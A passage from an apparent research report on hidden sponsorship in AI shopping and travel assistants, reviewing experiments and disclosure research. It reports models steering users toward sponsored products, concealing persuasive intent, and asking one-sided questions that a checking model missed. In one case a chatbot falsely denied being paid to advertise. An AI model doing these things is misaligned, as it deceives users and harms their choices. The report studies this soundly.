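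Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (September 2026) varied the party on whose behalf an AI shopping agent acted, according to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Its subtitle gives the finding as "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias". In the terms of section 1, a model would favour sponsors more when the prompt makes it a seller's agent than when it makes it a buyer's agent.

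The replication's results are consistent with this. When the user asked the model to drop the website's persona and act as an independent adviser, the average rate among the ten downloadable models fell from 47% to 20%, though the request made almost no difference to three of them. A user's request may also change the role less than rewriting the system prompt would, so this is only indirect evidence for Wadi and Ma's claim.

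### A test with a late-2026 model

Neither the original flight test nor the replication covers the leading models of late 2026. Li tested one of those models, GPT-6 Sol, but for a subtler kind of favouritism. Assistants often ask customers what they want before making a recommendation, and a question that covers only the sponsor's strengths can bias that recommendation.

In Li's experiment, GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question. The shopper answered truthfully, and a recommender that didn't know which product was sponsored used the answer to choose between two products. Suppose the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, the rival's are better in some other way, and the battery life is the same. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" The shopper answers comfort, so the recommender picks the sponsor's headphones, even though the shopper may care most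 about the rival's strength, which the question didn't mention.

Li compared three instructions across 40 cases:

| Instruction to the assistant | Sponsored product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask a useful, neutral question | 40% |
| The platform benefits from the sponsored product, but remain helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The mild instruction changed none of the choices. In 39 of the 40 cases, GPT-6 Sol's questions still covered the strengths of both products. The explicit instruction changed 12 choices, and in all 12 the shopper ended up with the worse product.

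This kind of steering would be hard to detect. Another model checked 20 of the conversations that followed the explicit instruction and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, though five shoppers had ended up with a clearly worse product. An auditor would have to examine the question the shopper was asked. The same checking model identified all 20 questions as one-sided.

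It is encouraging that the mild instruction had no effect, but this doesn't show that newer models would resist the prompt in the flight test. Li told the model to remain helpful and mentioned only that the platform would benefit, while Wu and colleagues asked the model to prioritise the sponsors. Li's cases were also variations on one simple pattern, with invented products and preferences.

### Are the models just following instructions?

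View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog post, argues that the flight test shows only that models follow instructions and is no evidence that ChatGPT or any other deployed assistant steers its users. It also criticises the researchers for treating the cheapest flight as the best one.

The post is right about deployed assistants. The airlines were real, but the sponsorships were invented. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with AI agents also used only ads that the researchers had designed. The results show what could happen if a deployer told an assistant to favour a sponsor, but they don't show how many deployers have done so.

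The design also made the models likely to comply. The prompt included an instruction to put sponsors first, and the user asked for a single suggestion. In the trials without reasoning, the model also had to leave out any further comment, so it couldn't recommend the sponsor and also mention the cheaper flight. Wu and colleagues report no control trials without a sponsorship instruction. Without that instruction, the models would presumably have chosen the more expensive flight much less often, but the exact size of its effect is unknown.

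The complaint about price is weaker, because a preference for better airlines can't explain why the models favoured sponsors overall. Real travellers do care about more than the fare, and the post suggests that a wealthy one might gladly pay extra for Emirates. But the flights had similar schedules, and the researchers chose the sponsors at random, so Emirates was as likely as any other airline to be the cheaper option.

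A model that recommends a sponsor because it was told to can still harm users. Airlines had to pay overrides to influence travel agents, but with most of these models a deployer could get a similar result by adding one sentence to the system prompt. Obedience also doesn't fully explain the results, because the models responded very differently to that sentence. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsor in most trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus with extended reasoning almost never did.

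These experiments also tested only prompt instructions. A developer could instead train a model to prefer certain sellers, for example by rewarding it for sponsored sales. Such a preference might be stronger than the one in the flight test. An auditor would not find it in the system prompt, and a user who asked the model to ignore its instructions might still get a biased recommendation.

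## Do users notice paid recommendations, and are they misled?

In experiments, most people didn't notice when a chatbot promoted particular products in its answers, and the promotion often changed what they chose. It is less certain that hidden payments mislead users, because that also depends on what users believe about the assistant and whether they would care about the payment. The evidence suggests that hidden payments mislead some users but not all. It is much clearer that an assistant misleads users when it falsely denies being paid.

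A hidden payment misleads a user if four conditions hold:

1. The user believes that the advice is impartial.
2. That belief is false.
3. The advice affects what the user chooses.
4. The user would have chosen differently, or trusted the assistant less, if told about the payment.

Suppose an AI assistant recommends a cruise line to the couple in section 1, and the line pays the deployer for the recommendation. If the couple assume that the assistant favours whoever pays, they have no false belief. If they had already settled on that line, the advice changed nothing. They might also have booked it just as happily if they had known about the payment. This test concerns the effect on the user, and the legal definition of deception, covered in section 8, is somewhat different.

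### What users expect

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. Of the respondents, 56% expected ads in AI answers within a year, but 65% considered them unacceptable and only 4% acceptable. More than a third of the written comments were about trust and objectivity, including worries about hidden ads.

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that people are more tolerant in practice. In a non-representative poll of 409 users in the United States, Britain and Canada, 83% said they would keep using free AI services that introduced ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid tier. But respondents tended to dislike ads that blurred the line between information and paid promotion, so their tolerance of ads doesn't imply that they would accept hidden ones.

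Interviews give a better idea of what people think while they read an answer. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 students at one university use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Participants often suspected that websites had paid for Copilot to cite them. They were less concerned about Copilot favouring Microsoft's own pages, which one of them called "just basic business".

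But the same participants generally trusted answers with citations, and often saw no need to open the links. They tended to suspect payment when a result looked out of place, so they probably would not have suspected a paid recommendation that fitted the request well.

People also disagree about the same assistant. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), seven people tried a chatbot that gave product advice. One praised it for having no apparent "agenda or narrative", while two others thought a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive products.

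Some users object to recommendations that merely look paid for. According to AdExchanger's *Can AI Chatbots Run Ads Without Losing Consumer Trust*, OpenAI dropped from ChatGPT some unpaid promotional content that resembled ads after a strong consumer backlash. The backlash suggests that these users did not expect every recommendation to be an ad.

None of these studies asked a representative sample whether they believe an assistant's recommendations are independent of payment. The available evidence suggests that users know in general that AI companies want advertisers' money, but often don't apply this knowledge when they read a particular answer.

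### A chatbot that slipped in ads

The most detailed study of whether people notice such ads is *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues. They built a chatbot that inferred the user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product and worked it into the reply. For example, if someone asked for a diet and exercise routine, it could suggest the app MyFitnessPal.

The 179 participants used the chatbot for everyday tasks, such as planning a weekend away, without knowing that the study was about advertising. One version had no ads, another had undisclosed ads, and the third had ads labeled "Sponsored". Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4o, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people.

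In the groups that received ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant who noticed Coursera and LinkedIn assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy, which is the kind of false belief that the first two conditions describe. Only 35% of all participants, including those who saw no ads, felt able to tell when a chatbot was advertising.

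The conversations contained nearly eight ads on average, so people might miss occasional ads more easily. Awareness was similarly low in an earlier study of AI answers containing ads, where only 60 of 175 participants mentioned the ads before learning about them (Zelch, 2024).

Participants also found the GPT-4o chatbot more helpful with hidden ads than without ads, even though the ads made it a few percent worse at tasks such as maths and coding. Those who saw undisclosed ads from GPT-4o viewed the products 19.1% more positively than any other group did. GPT-3.5 advertised more clumsily, and one user described it as "more of a salesperson". Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the comparison suggests that better models make ads harder to recognise.

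### Is the belief in impartiality false?

In these experiments, anyone who thought the chatbot was impartial was wrong, because the researchers had told it to promote certain products. It is much harder to say that people are wrong to think the assistants they use every day are impartial. The main known payments are for labelled ads (see section 4), and OpenAI promises that these don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI keeps that promise, users who believe that advertisers don't influence the answers are right.

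Advice is also still impartial if the payment doesn't affect the recommendation, which may be true of some of the affiliate links in section 4. But a deployer could easily bias an assistant's advice, since most of the models Wu and colleagues tested usually recommended the more expensive sponsored flight when prompted to favour sponsors.

### Choosing an e-book

Hidden promotion can strongly affect what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They secretly marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

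Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books had benefited. The last column of the table shows the average share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
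| Chatbot listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade the user | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade the user, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade the user and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first made little difference in either the search engine or the chat. Persuasion by the chatbot made a large difference, and the five models were about equally persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but its persuasion was also harder to detect.

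Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them without labels, and only 14.6% did when it concealed its intent. Those who noticed bias identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of 80% and 68%, respectively.

The chatbot rarely made things up to persuade people. It praised the sponsored books lavishly, and when it persuaded openly without labels, its descriptions of them averaged 67 words longer than those of the other books. But participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. A travel agent could similarly praise one ship and mention the drawbacks of the others. The models chose these techniques themselves, so the study can't show for certain which ones caused the effect.

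The participants risked very little because they expected to receive the book free. Someone spending $4,000 on a cruise would presumably think harder and might check elsewhere. But real sponsors could promote products that already matched the user's tastes, which might make the persuasion more effective.

Many participants in Tang and colleagues' study said the chatbot had influenced them, though the study didn't measure purchases. Some said they had completely "outsourced" their decisions to it, according to Tang and Shin (2026) in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*.

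### Influence without a false belief

People can follow a biased recommendation even when warned about the bias. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 528 people in the UK spent up to ten minutes discussing two Haruki Murakami novels with a GPT-4 shopping assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one book subtly without lying, and told participants that it served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

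Werner and colleagues estimated that 36% of participants would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had favoured it. Despite the explanation, 39% said afterwards that they had not noticed the steering. The effect was somewhat weaker but still substantial among those who did notice. The choice was hypothetical and the two books were deliberately similar, so people's minds were probably easy to change.

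If an assistant can influence people who know that it works for a seller, its influence can't depend entirely on users falsely believing it is impartial. This complicates the argument that hidden payments mislead people. Some of the effect may come from ordinary salesmanship, which users can recognise and still find convincing.

### Would knowing about the payment have mattered?

The labelled version of the e-book experiment is the best available test of whether knowing about the sponsorship would have changed people's choices. People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often when they were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and those books were labelled "Sponsored". The difference was not statistically significant, but the labels may still have had an effect, since the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The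 comparison is also imperfect because the unlabelled group took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

The effect may have been small because participants understood the labels and didn't care, in which case omitting the labels would have misled few people about anything that mattered to them. Or participants may have seen the labels without realising that they should also discount the chatbot's arguments. Salvi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since accuracy in spotting the promotion was only 35.1% even with labels.

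The labels may have informed more people than the accuracy score suggests. The survey asked about bias and promotional steering, and a participant who saw a "Sponsored" label might have regarded it as ordinary advertising and answered no.

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a choice between their book and $1 in cash. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group. The fall of 1.2 points in the search group was not significant.

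A fall of 5 points from about 35% means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book gave it up, while most still wanted theirs. The fall was just as large among participants who had already seen the labels, so the people who gave up their book were probably reacting to the news that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, not just to the sponsorship.

In Tang and colleagues' study, the label was a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each reply that contained an ad. Of the 58 people in the labelled groups, 30 (51.7%) noticed the link, but only two clicked it and saw the explanation of why they were being shown the ad and which products the chatbot had promoted.

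Even so, the label seems to have lowered trust. Participants using GPT-4o rated the labelled version lower than the unlabelled one on every quality in the questionnaire, including credibility and helpfulness. The label also made people less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. About half of them hadn't noticed the label, so its effect on those who had may have been larger than the average.

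Some participants cared about the ads once they recognised them. One asked the chatbot, "What? Are you advertising products to me?" and another told it to "remove the portion about Nike, please." Many more people tried to control the ads by asking the chatbot than by clicking the link.

But after learning about the ads, Zelch's participants rated the answers almost as informative and coherent as before, with average scores falling by no more than 0.2 on a six-point scale. These ratings measured the quality of the text, and a person can think an answer is well written while trusting its recommendation less.

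*LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that researchers have done comparatively little systematic evaluation of the effects of disclosing ads in AI answers. So far, there is reasonable evidence that disclosure lowers some users' trust, but weak evidence that it changes what they choose.

### Can silence mislead?

An assistant that never mentions a payment can still imply that there isn't one, because people ask it for help and it replies as a helper. As section 4 described, ChatGPT often presents its recommendations as personal opinions, such as "my pick". If it cites a ship's quiet cabins and good food when it recommends a cruise line, the couple will naturally assume it chose the line for those reasons. If the real reason is the deployer's contract with the line, the answer gives them a false impression. *Advertising in AI Models* (2026), a journal commentary, makes a related argument that companies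 could use hidden prompts to steer users without their knowledge.

One reply is that users should expect this from a free service. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* argues that the technology industry's turn to advertising was always predictable. It quotes an early paper by Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, who expected ad-funded search engines to be biased towards advertisers and whose own company, Google, now gets most of its revenue from ads.

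This reply has some merit, since many of Seymour's participants suspected that websites paid for citations. But knowing that sellers fund a service doesn't tell users which answers sellers paid to influence. OpenAI has also told users that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers, so it could hardly argue that users should have expected them to. When a company labels some of its ads, users can reasonably conclude that no one paid for the unlabeled text.

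An assistant can mislead users even if everything it says about a product is true. Its recommendation implies that the product is probably the best choice, and a hidden payment makes that less reliable. As an invented example, suppose two cruise lines are equally likely to be the better one for a couple, and an impartial assistant would identify the better one 80% of the time. If the deployer's assistant automatically recommends its sponsor in 60% of conversations and gives impartial advice in the rest, it will recommend the better one only 62% of the time.

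| | Chance of recommending the sponsor |
|---|---|
| Sponsor is the better line | 60% + (40% × 80%) = 92% |
| Sponsor is the worse line | 60% + (40% × 20%) = 68% |

When this assistant recommends the sponsor, the chance that the sponsor is the better line is 92 ÷ (92 + 68), or about 58%. A couple who believe the assistant is impartial would put it at 80%, which is far too high even if every fact it gives about the ship is correct. When the assistant recommends the other line, the chance that that line is better is still 80%, so the couple need to know which line is the sponsor, not just that the assistant has sponsors.

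The sponsored product may be the best one. If so, the couple lose nothing on this booking, although they may trust the assistant too much next time. The e-book experiment somewhat supports this defence, because participants who had faced persuasion kept their books as often as the others and were about as confident that they had chosen well. Taste in books is personal, and the sponsored ones might have been just as enjoyable.

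But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship did not indicate quality, and the chatbot still persuaded most people to choose one. The defence is even weaker when the options are easier to compare, as in the flight test in section 5, where the sponsored ticket cost far more for a similar journey.

Undisclosed commissions are therefore most likely to mislead users when an assistant presents itself as a neutral adviser and its deployer has given users no reason to doubt this. They are much less likely to mislead users on a cruise line's own website, where users know that the assistant is there to sell the company's cruises.

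### When an assistant denies being paid

One of Tang and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant complained, "It LIED to me," and said the chatbot had tried to mislead them with something "technically true".

The denial could be true in a narrow sense, because any payment goes to a company, not the chatbot. But a user who asks this question wants to know whether money is affecting the recommendations, so a plain "no" would mislead them if a seller were paying the deployer to promote its products.

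The arguments for staying silent about a commission don't justify falsely denying one. Users might ordinarily expect sellers to pay for a free service, but someone who asks about commissions and is told there are none has good reason to abandon that expectation. The answer is false, or at best highly misleading, even if the recommended product is good. The user's question also suggests that the payment matters to them.

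An assistant that declines to answer is less misleading, because the user can remain suspicious. Anthropic's rules for deployers (section 4) similarly distinguish confidentiality from deception.

A deployer could cause an assistant to falsely deny a payment without telling it to. If an outside tool supplied the ad, or a developer had trained the model to prefer certain sellers, the model might have no information about the payment and guess that there was none. The user would be just as misinformed as if the deployer had ordered the denial, though the deployer would have been careless rather than dishonest. An assistant without this information should say that it doesn't know whether anyone has paid.

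One participant's complaint isn't enough to establish how often assistants deny being paid. Most users may never find out, because they don't ask. About 18 of Tang and colleagues' participants asked their chatbot something about the advertising, and none of Seymour and colleagues' 20 participants asked Copilot how it produced its answers. Relatively few users would therefore learn about the payments even if assistants answered honestly, and a false answer would mislead those who were careful enough to ask.

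## Does disclosing a payment protect the person advised?

Disclosure often fails to protect the person advised, and in several experiments it left people worse off than no disclosure did. It works best when advisers can refuse the payment, because many would rather refuse it than disclose it. Nearly all of this evidence is about human advisers, and only some of it should apply to AI assistants.

If an agent tells the couple in section 1 that a cruise line is paying for the recommendation, they might trust the recommendation less. The agent might also give better advice, knowing that the couple has been warned. Either effect can fail to occur or even reverse.

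### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation of the same title reports the design and results in full.

The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were advisers, who examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The rest were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received one adviser's written suggestion of its value. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate answer.

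In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. One of these groups disclosed the conflict in large bold type under the suggestion, and the other kept it hidden.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high answer, hidden | Adviser gains from a high answer, disclosed |
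|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4 and made estimators more sceptical. Their answers were $3.35 below the suggestions when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below when it was disclosed. But the extra $2.67 they took off didn't make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration.

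Cain suggests two reasons the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount what they said, and they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect called moral licensing.

The results for estimators are weaker than those for advisers. The average answer in the disclosure group almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, because people tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice raised their answers. Estimators in that group still made larger errors because their answers varied more, but the fall in their earnings was only borderline significant.

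In a second study, which avoided some of these problems, Cain asked 261 people about four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500.

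*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) extended this research, and Sunita Sah directly replicated its main study in 2019. In both studies, advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing. Like Cain and colleagues, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made recipients' estimates higher or less accurate. When she combined the two studies, however, recipients earned less with disclosure than without it.

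Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A travel agent who favours a high-paying cruise line may sincerely think it is the best, so clients would find the bias harder to judge. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

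### Pressure to please the adviser

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers and had one advise the other on which of two lotteries to enter. Both could see the prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred lottery A. The adviser won a prize only if the other person chose B.

When advisers kept their payment secret, 42% of choosers picked B. When advisers disclosed it, 76% did, even though disclosure tended to lower choosers' trust. Choosers who were told felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about saying no. When the top prize was a $50 voucher instead of a $20 one, disclosure still raised the share choosing B, from 30% to 75%.

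Sah and colleagues compare hearing such a disclosure to meeting a beggar in the street. "I get a prize only if you choose B" is a warning, but it also sounds like a request. A couple sitting across from a friendly travel agent might feel mean turning down a cruise after hearing that the agent would lose $600.

People may also worry that refusing advice will look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, tested this partly on a ferry, where a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. The ticket was chosen by 8% of passengers when he made no recommendation, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he also said he would earn a bonus if they took it.

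The lottery experiments also tested ways of reducing the pressure. These figures cover choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery.

| How the chooser learned of the conflict and decided | Followed the bad advice |
|---|---|
| Adviser disclosed it | 84% |
| Experimenter disclosed it in a private note | 52% |
| Adviser disclosed it, and the chooser decided in front of the adviser | 88% |
| Same choosers, after a chance to change their minds in private | 50% |

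The first two rows come from one experiment and the last two from another. Both changes clearly helped compared with a face-to-face disclosure, but it's less clear that they made disclosure better than no disclosure. The first experiment, which tested the private note, had no group without disclosure. In the second, only 28% followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed nothing. Among people who decided in private from the start, 15% followed it without disclosure and 59% with it.

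### Ignoring the disclosure or overreacting to it

Outside the laboratory, people who learn about a payment may not act any differently. The Cleveland Clinic mailed patients a letter before their appointments if their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth at least $20,000. Of the patients sent the letter, 57% knew about the relationship, but recipients trusted their doctors as much as patients who received no letter did. Sick patients can't easily look for another doctor, so the information may have been of little use to them.

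Experts can be just as unresponsive to disclosure. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal, with 885 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, that randomly gave reviewers the authors' disclosures or withheld them. The disclosures did not affect the reviewers' recommendations, according to Maderer's *Study* (2019), a university news release.

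People can also react too strongly to a disclosure. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that people wanted to leave advisers who disclosed a conflict even when the advice was demonstrably good. If travel customers respond this way, an agent who discloses a commission could lose business to one who takes the same commission and says nothing.

### Mortgage brokers and one-sided disclosure

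A mortgage broker arranges a loan between a borrower and a lender. In the early 2000s, US lenders often paid brokers extra for loans with higher interest rates. On a $100,000 loan, a broker could earn about $1,000 extra if the rate was a quarter of a percentage point above the lender's standard rate. The US housing department thought that many borrowers wrongly believed brokers were looking for the best deal for them. In 2002, it proposed that brokers disclose these payments.

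Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tested disclosure on about 500 recent mortgage customers in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004). They randomly divided the customers into five groups and showed everyone the costs of two hypothetical loans, one of them from a broker. For three of the groups, the form for the broker's loan also disclosed the lender's payment to the broker. Each person compared the loans twice, once when the broker's loan was cheaper and once when both loans cost the same.

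| | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Chose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| Had no preference when the costs were equal | 78–83% | 25–30% |

When the two loans cost the same, most people who expressed a preference chose the one representing a direct lender's loan over the one representing a broker's. The proposed rule did not cover direct lenders, even though they could earn just as much from a high interest rate. For example, a broker's form might show a $4,000 charge, a $2,500 payment from the lender and a net cost of $1,500. A direct lender could charge the borrower the same $1,500 without showing what it earned from the interest rate.

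The same thing could happen with travel. Suppose an agent had to disclose the $468 commission on the couple's cruise, while the cruise line's website disclosed nothing. The couple might think they would save $468 by booking direct, even if the price was the same.

Lacko and Pappalardo used shortened forms, which made people more likely to read the disclosure. They therefore treat the results as an estimate of its effect on people who notice and read it. In a real stack of mortgage papers, the disclosure would confuse fewer people but also inform fewer.

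Disclosure was also less likely to help in this test because both loans came with clear total costs, so a careful borrower could choose between them without knowing what the broker earned. The couple can't compare two cruises by a single number, so knowing the agent's incentives could be more useful to them.

### A disclosure rule for one kind of insurance

Sellers can also get around a disclosure rule that covers only some products. From July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on investment-linked life insurance. For *Understanding the Incentives of Commissions Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2012) sent trained people posing as customers on 149 visits to insurance agents before the rule and 108 after it.

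Once agents had to disclose their commissions on investment-linked policies, they recommended those policies much less often. Instead, they recommended whole life insurance, which paid them even higher commissions that they didn't have to disclose. Whole life insurance was also usually a poor choice for the customer. In one example, a customer who bought cheaper insurance and saved the difference in a bank could end up with almost seven times as much money.

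The study compared visits before and after the rule, so other changes in the market could explain part of the shift. Commissions were probably not the only cause of bad advice, since *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) also considers agents' limited knowledge of the products. But the agents' behavior changed as their incentives would predict. They gave better advice when the customer mentioned having spoken to another agent.

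### When advisers can refuse the payment

Disclosure worked best in an experiment that let advisers turn down the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein asked people to estimate the number of filled dots in a grid with 900 positions. These people saw only nine of the positions, while their advisers knew the correct number.

In the first version, advisers earned up to $10 if the other person guessed too high. In the second, they could choose to earn $5 for an accurate guess instead. Advisers knew in advance whether they would have to disclose how they earned their money.

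| | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser could not refuse the conflict** | | |
| Average exaggeration by the adviser | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| People who guessed within 10 dots | 27% | 13% |
| **Adviser could refuse the conflict** | | |
| Average exaggeration by the adviser | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| People who guessed within 10 dots | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure had the opposite effect when advisers could choose whether to accept the conflict of interest. When the conflict would stay hidden, 63% of advisers accepted it, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. Advisers who refused earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted earned $3.33. Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

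In a third version with 248 advisers, voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as compulsory disclosure. When the conflict stayed hidden, 39% of advisers accepted it, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. But the researchers told people if their adviser had chosen not to disclose, whereas a travel agent's customers would have to notice that themselves.

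The effect of disclosure also seems to depend on professional norms. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers believe that clients come first and increase it when they believe that self-interest comes first. A disclosure rule might therefore improve the advice at one travel agency and worsen it at another with strict sales targets.

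### Banning the commission

A regulator can also ban the payment. At the start of 2013, the UK banned financial advisers from taking commission on new retail investment advice, so they had to charge their clients instead. In the economic model in section 2, such a ban sets both commissions to zero, which removes the bias.

The UK ban on commissions seems to have reduced bias. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the UK regulator found that advisers were selling fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or nothing. Product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commissions, though some clients were paying more for the advice itself. The same reforms also raised the qualifications that advisers needed, which may explain part of the improvement.

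Anagol and colleagues note that, before the ban, opponents argued that few people would pay for independent advice. A fee is particularly hard to justify for someone with little money. A £1,000 fee takes 1% of a £100,000 investment but 20% of a £5,000 one. A 3% commission on £5,000 would be only £150, and the customer would not be billed for it.

The 2014 review found little evidence that advice had become much less available. But a 2016 review by the regulator and the Treasury concluded that advice was affordable mainly for wealthier people. Some people who went without advice may have been better off than with biased advice, while others probably left their savings in cash or chose badly by themselves.

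The ban didn't remove every conflict. An adviser who charges a percentage of the client's investments still has a reason to discourage the client from withdrawing money to pay off a mortgage. But the fee doesn't depend on which company's fund the client buys.

A similar ban for AI assistants might do less harm to poorer users, because answering one more question costs a company far less than an hour of a human adviser's time. But companies use advertising to pay for free assistants. If they lost that income, they could limit the free versions or charge for them. Users who couldn't afford a subscription would lose the most.

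### What should carry over to AI assistants

The social pressure to follow an adviser's recommendation after a disclosure probably carries over least to AI assistants. An AI assistant doesn't lose a prize when a user rejects its advice, and a user who suspects bias can close the chat without insulting anyone. Most users also decide in private. So the large increases in bad choices after face-to-face disclosure are a poor guide to the effect of a disclosure label in a chat window.

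Blog posts are a closer comparison to AI assistants, since the reader never meets the adviser. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosing a sponsor could make a blogger more persuasive, because readers took the sponsorship as a sign of expertise. The effect shrank when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. However, labels lowered trust in the chatbot experiments in section 6, so disclosure may not make an AI assistant more credible.

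People should find it almost as hard to discount advice from an AI assistant as from a human adviser, because the difficulty depends on the person receiving the advice. In section 6's invented example, the couple would need to know how often the assistant automatically recommended its sponsor in order to discount the recommendation correctly, and a "Sponsored" label wouldn't show that.

Users of AI assistants also lose some of the clues a human adviser might give. A travel agent who dislikes a cruise line may hesitate or sound unconvincing when asked, "Would you book this yourself?" Customers can misread such signs, but an AI assistant can answer just as fluently whether or not its system prompt includes an instruction to favour the sponsor.

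Moral licensing is unlikely to work the same way in an AI assistant, since the model doesn't keep the commission and has no obvious reason to feel less guilty after disclosing it. The people who run the assistant might still feel that a disclosure label excuses stronger selling. They could also test many versions of a recommendation and keep whichever sold best with the label attached. This could produce the same exaggeration as in the coin-jar experiment, even if nobody at the company meant to cancel the label's effect.

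The finding about refusing conflicts of interest is the most encouraging for AI assistants. Developers and deployers can usually choose whether to take a seller's money, and a company that refuses can advertise the fact, as Anthropic does with its promise to keep Claude free of ads. However, most advisers who refused in the experiment cited ethical reasons, and they gave up only a few dollars. A company with a revenue target in the billions may be harder to deter from taking sellers' money.

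The Indian insurance case should also be a warning against requiring companies to disclose only some payments. If a company has to label ads but doesn't have to disclose referral fees or payments through outside tools, it has a reason to earn its money from payments users can't see.

None of these effects can occur unless the user reads the disclosure. Someone who tells an AI agent to book a cruise might see the disclosure only in the confirmation, after the agent has paid. A chance to cancel would help some people. In the lottery experiment, 43% of those who had followed bad advice that came with a disclosure changed their minds once the adviser had left. But they could look at both sets of prizes again, whereas a user with only a booking confirmation wouldn't know what the alternatives were.

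## Which laws already require AI assistants to disclose payment?

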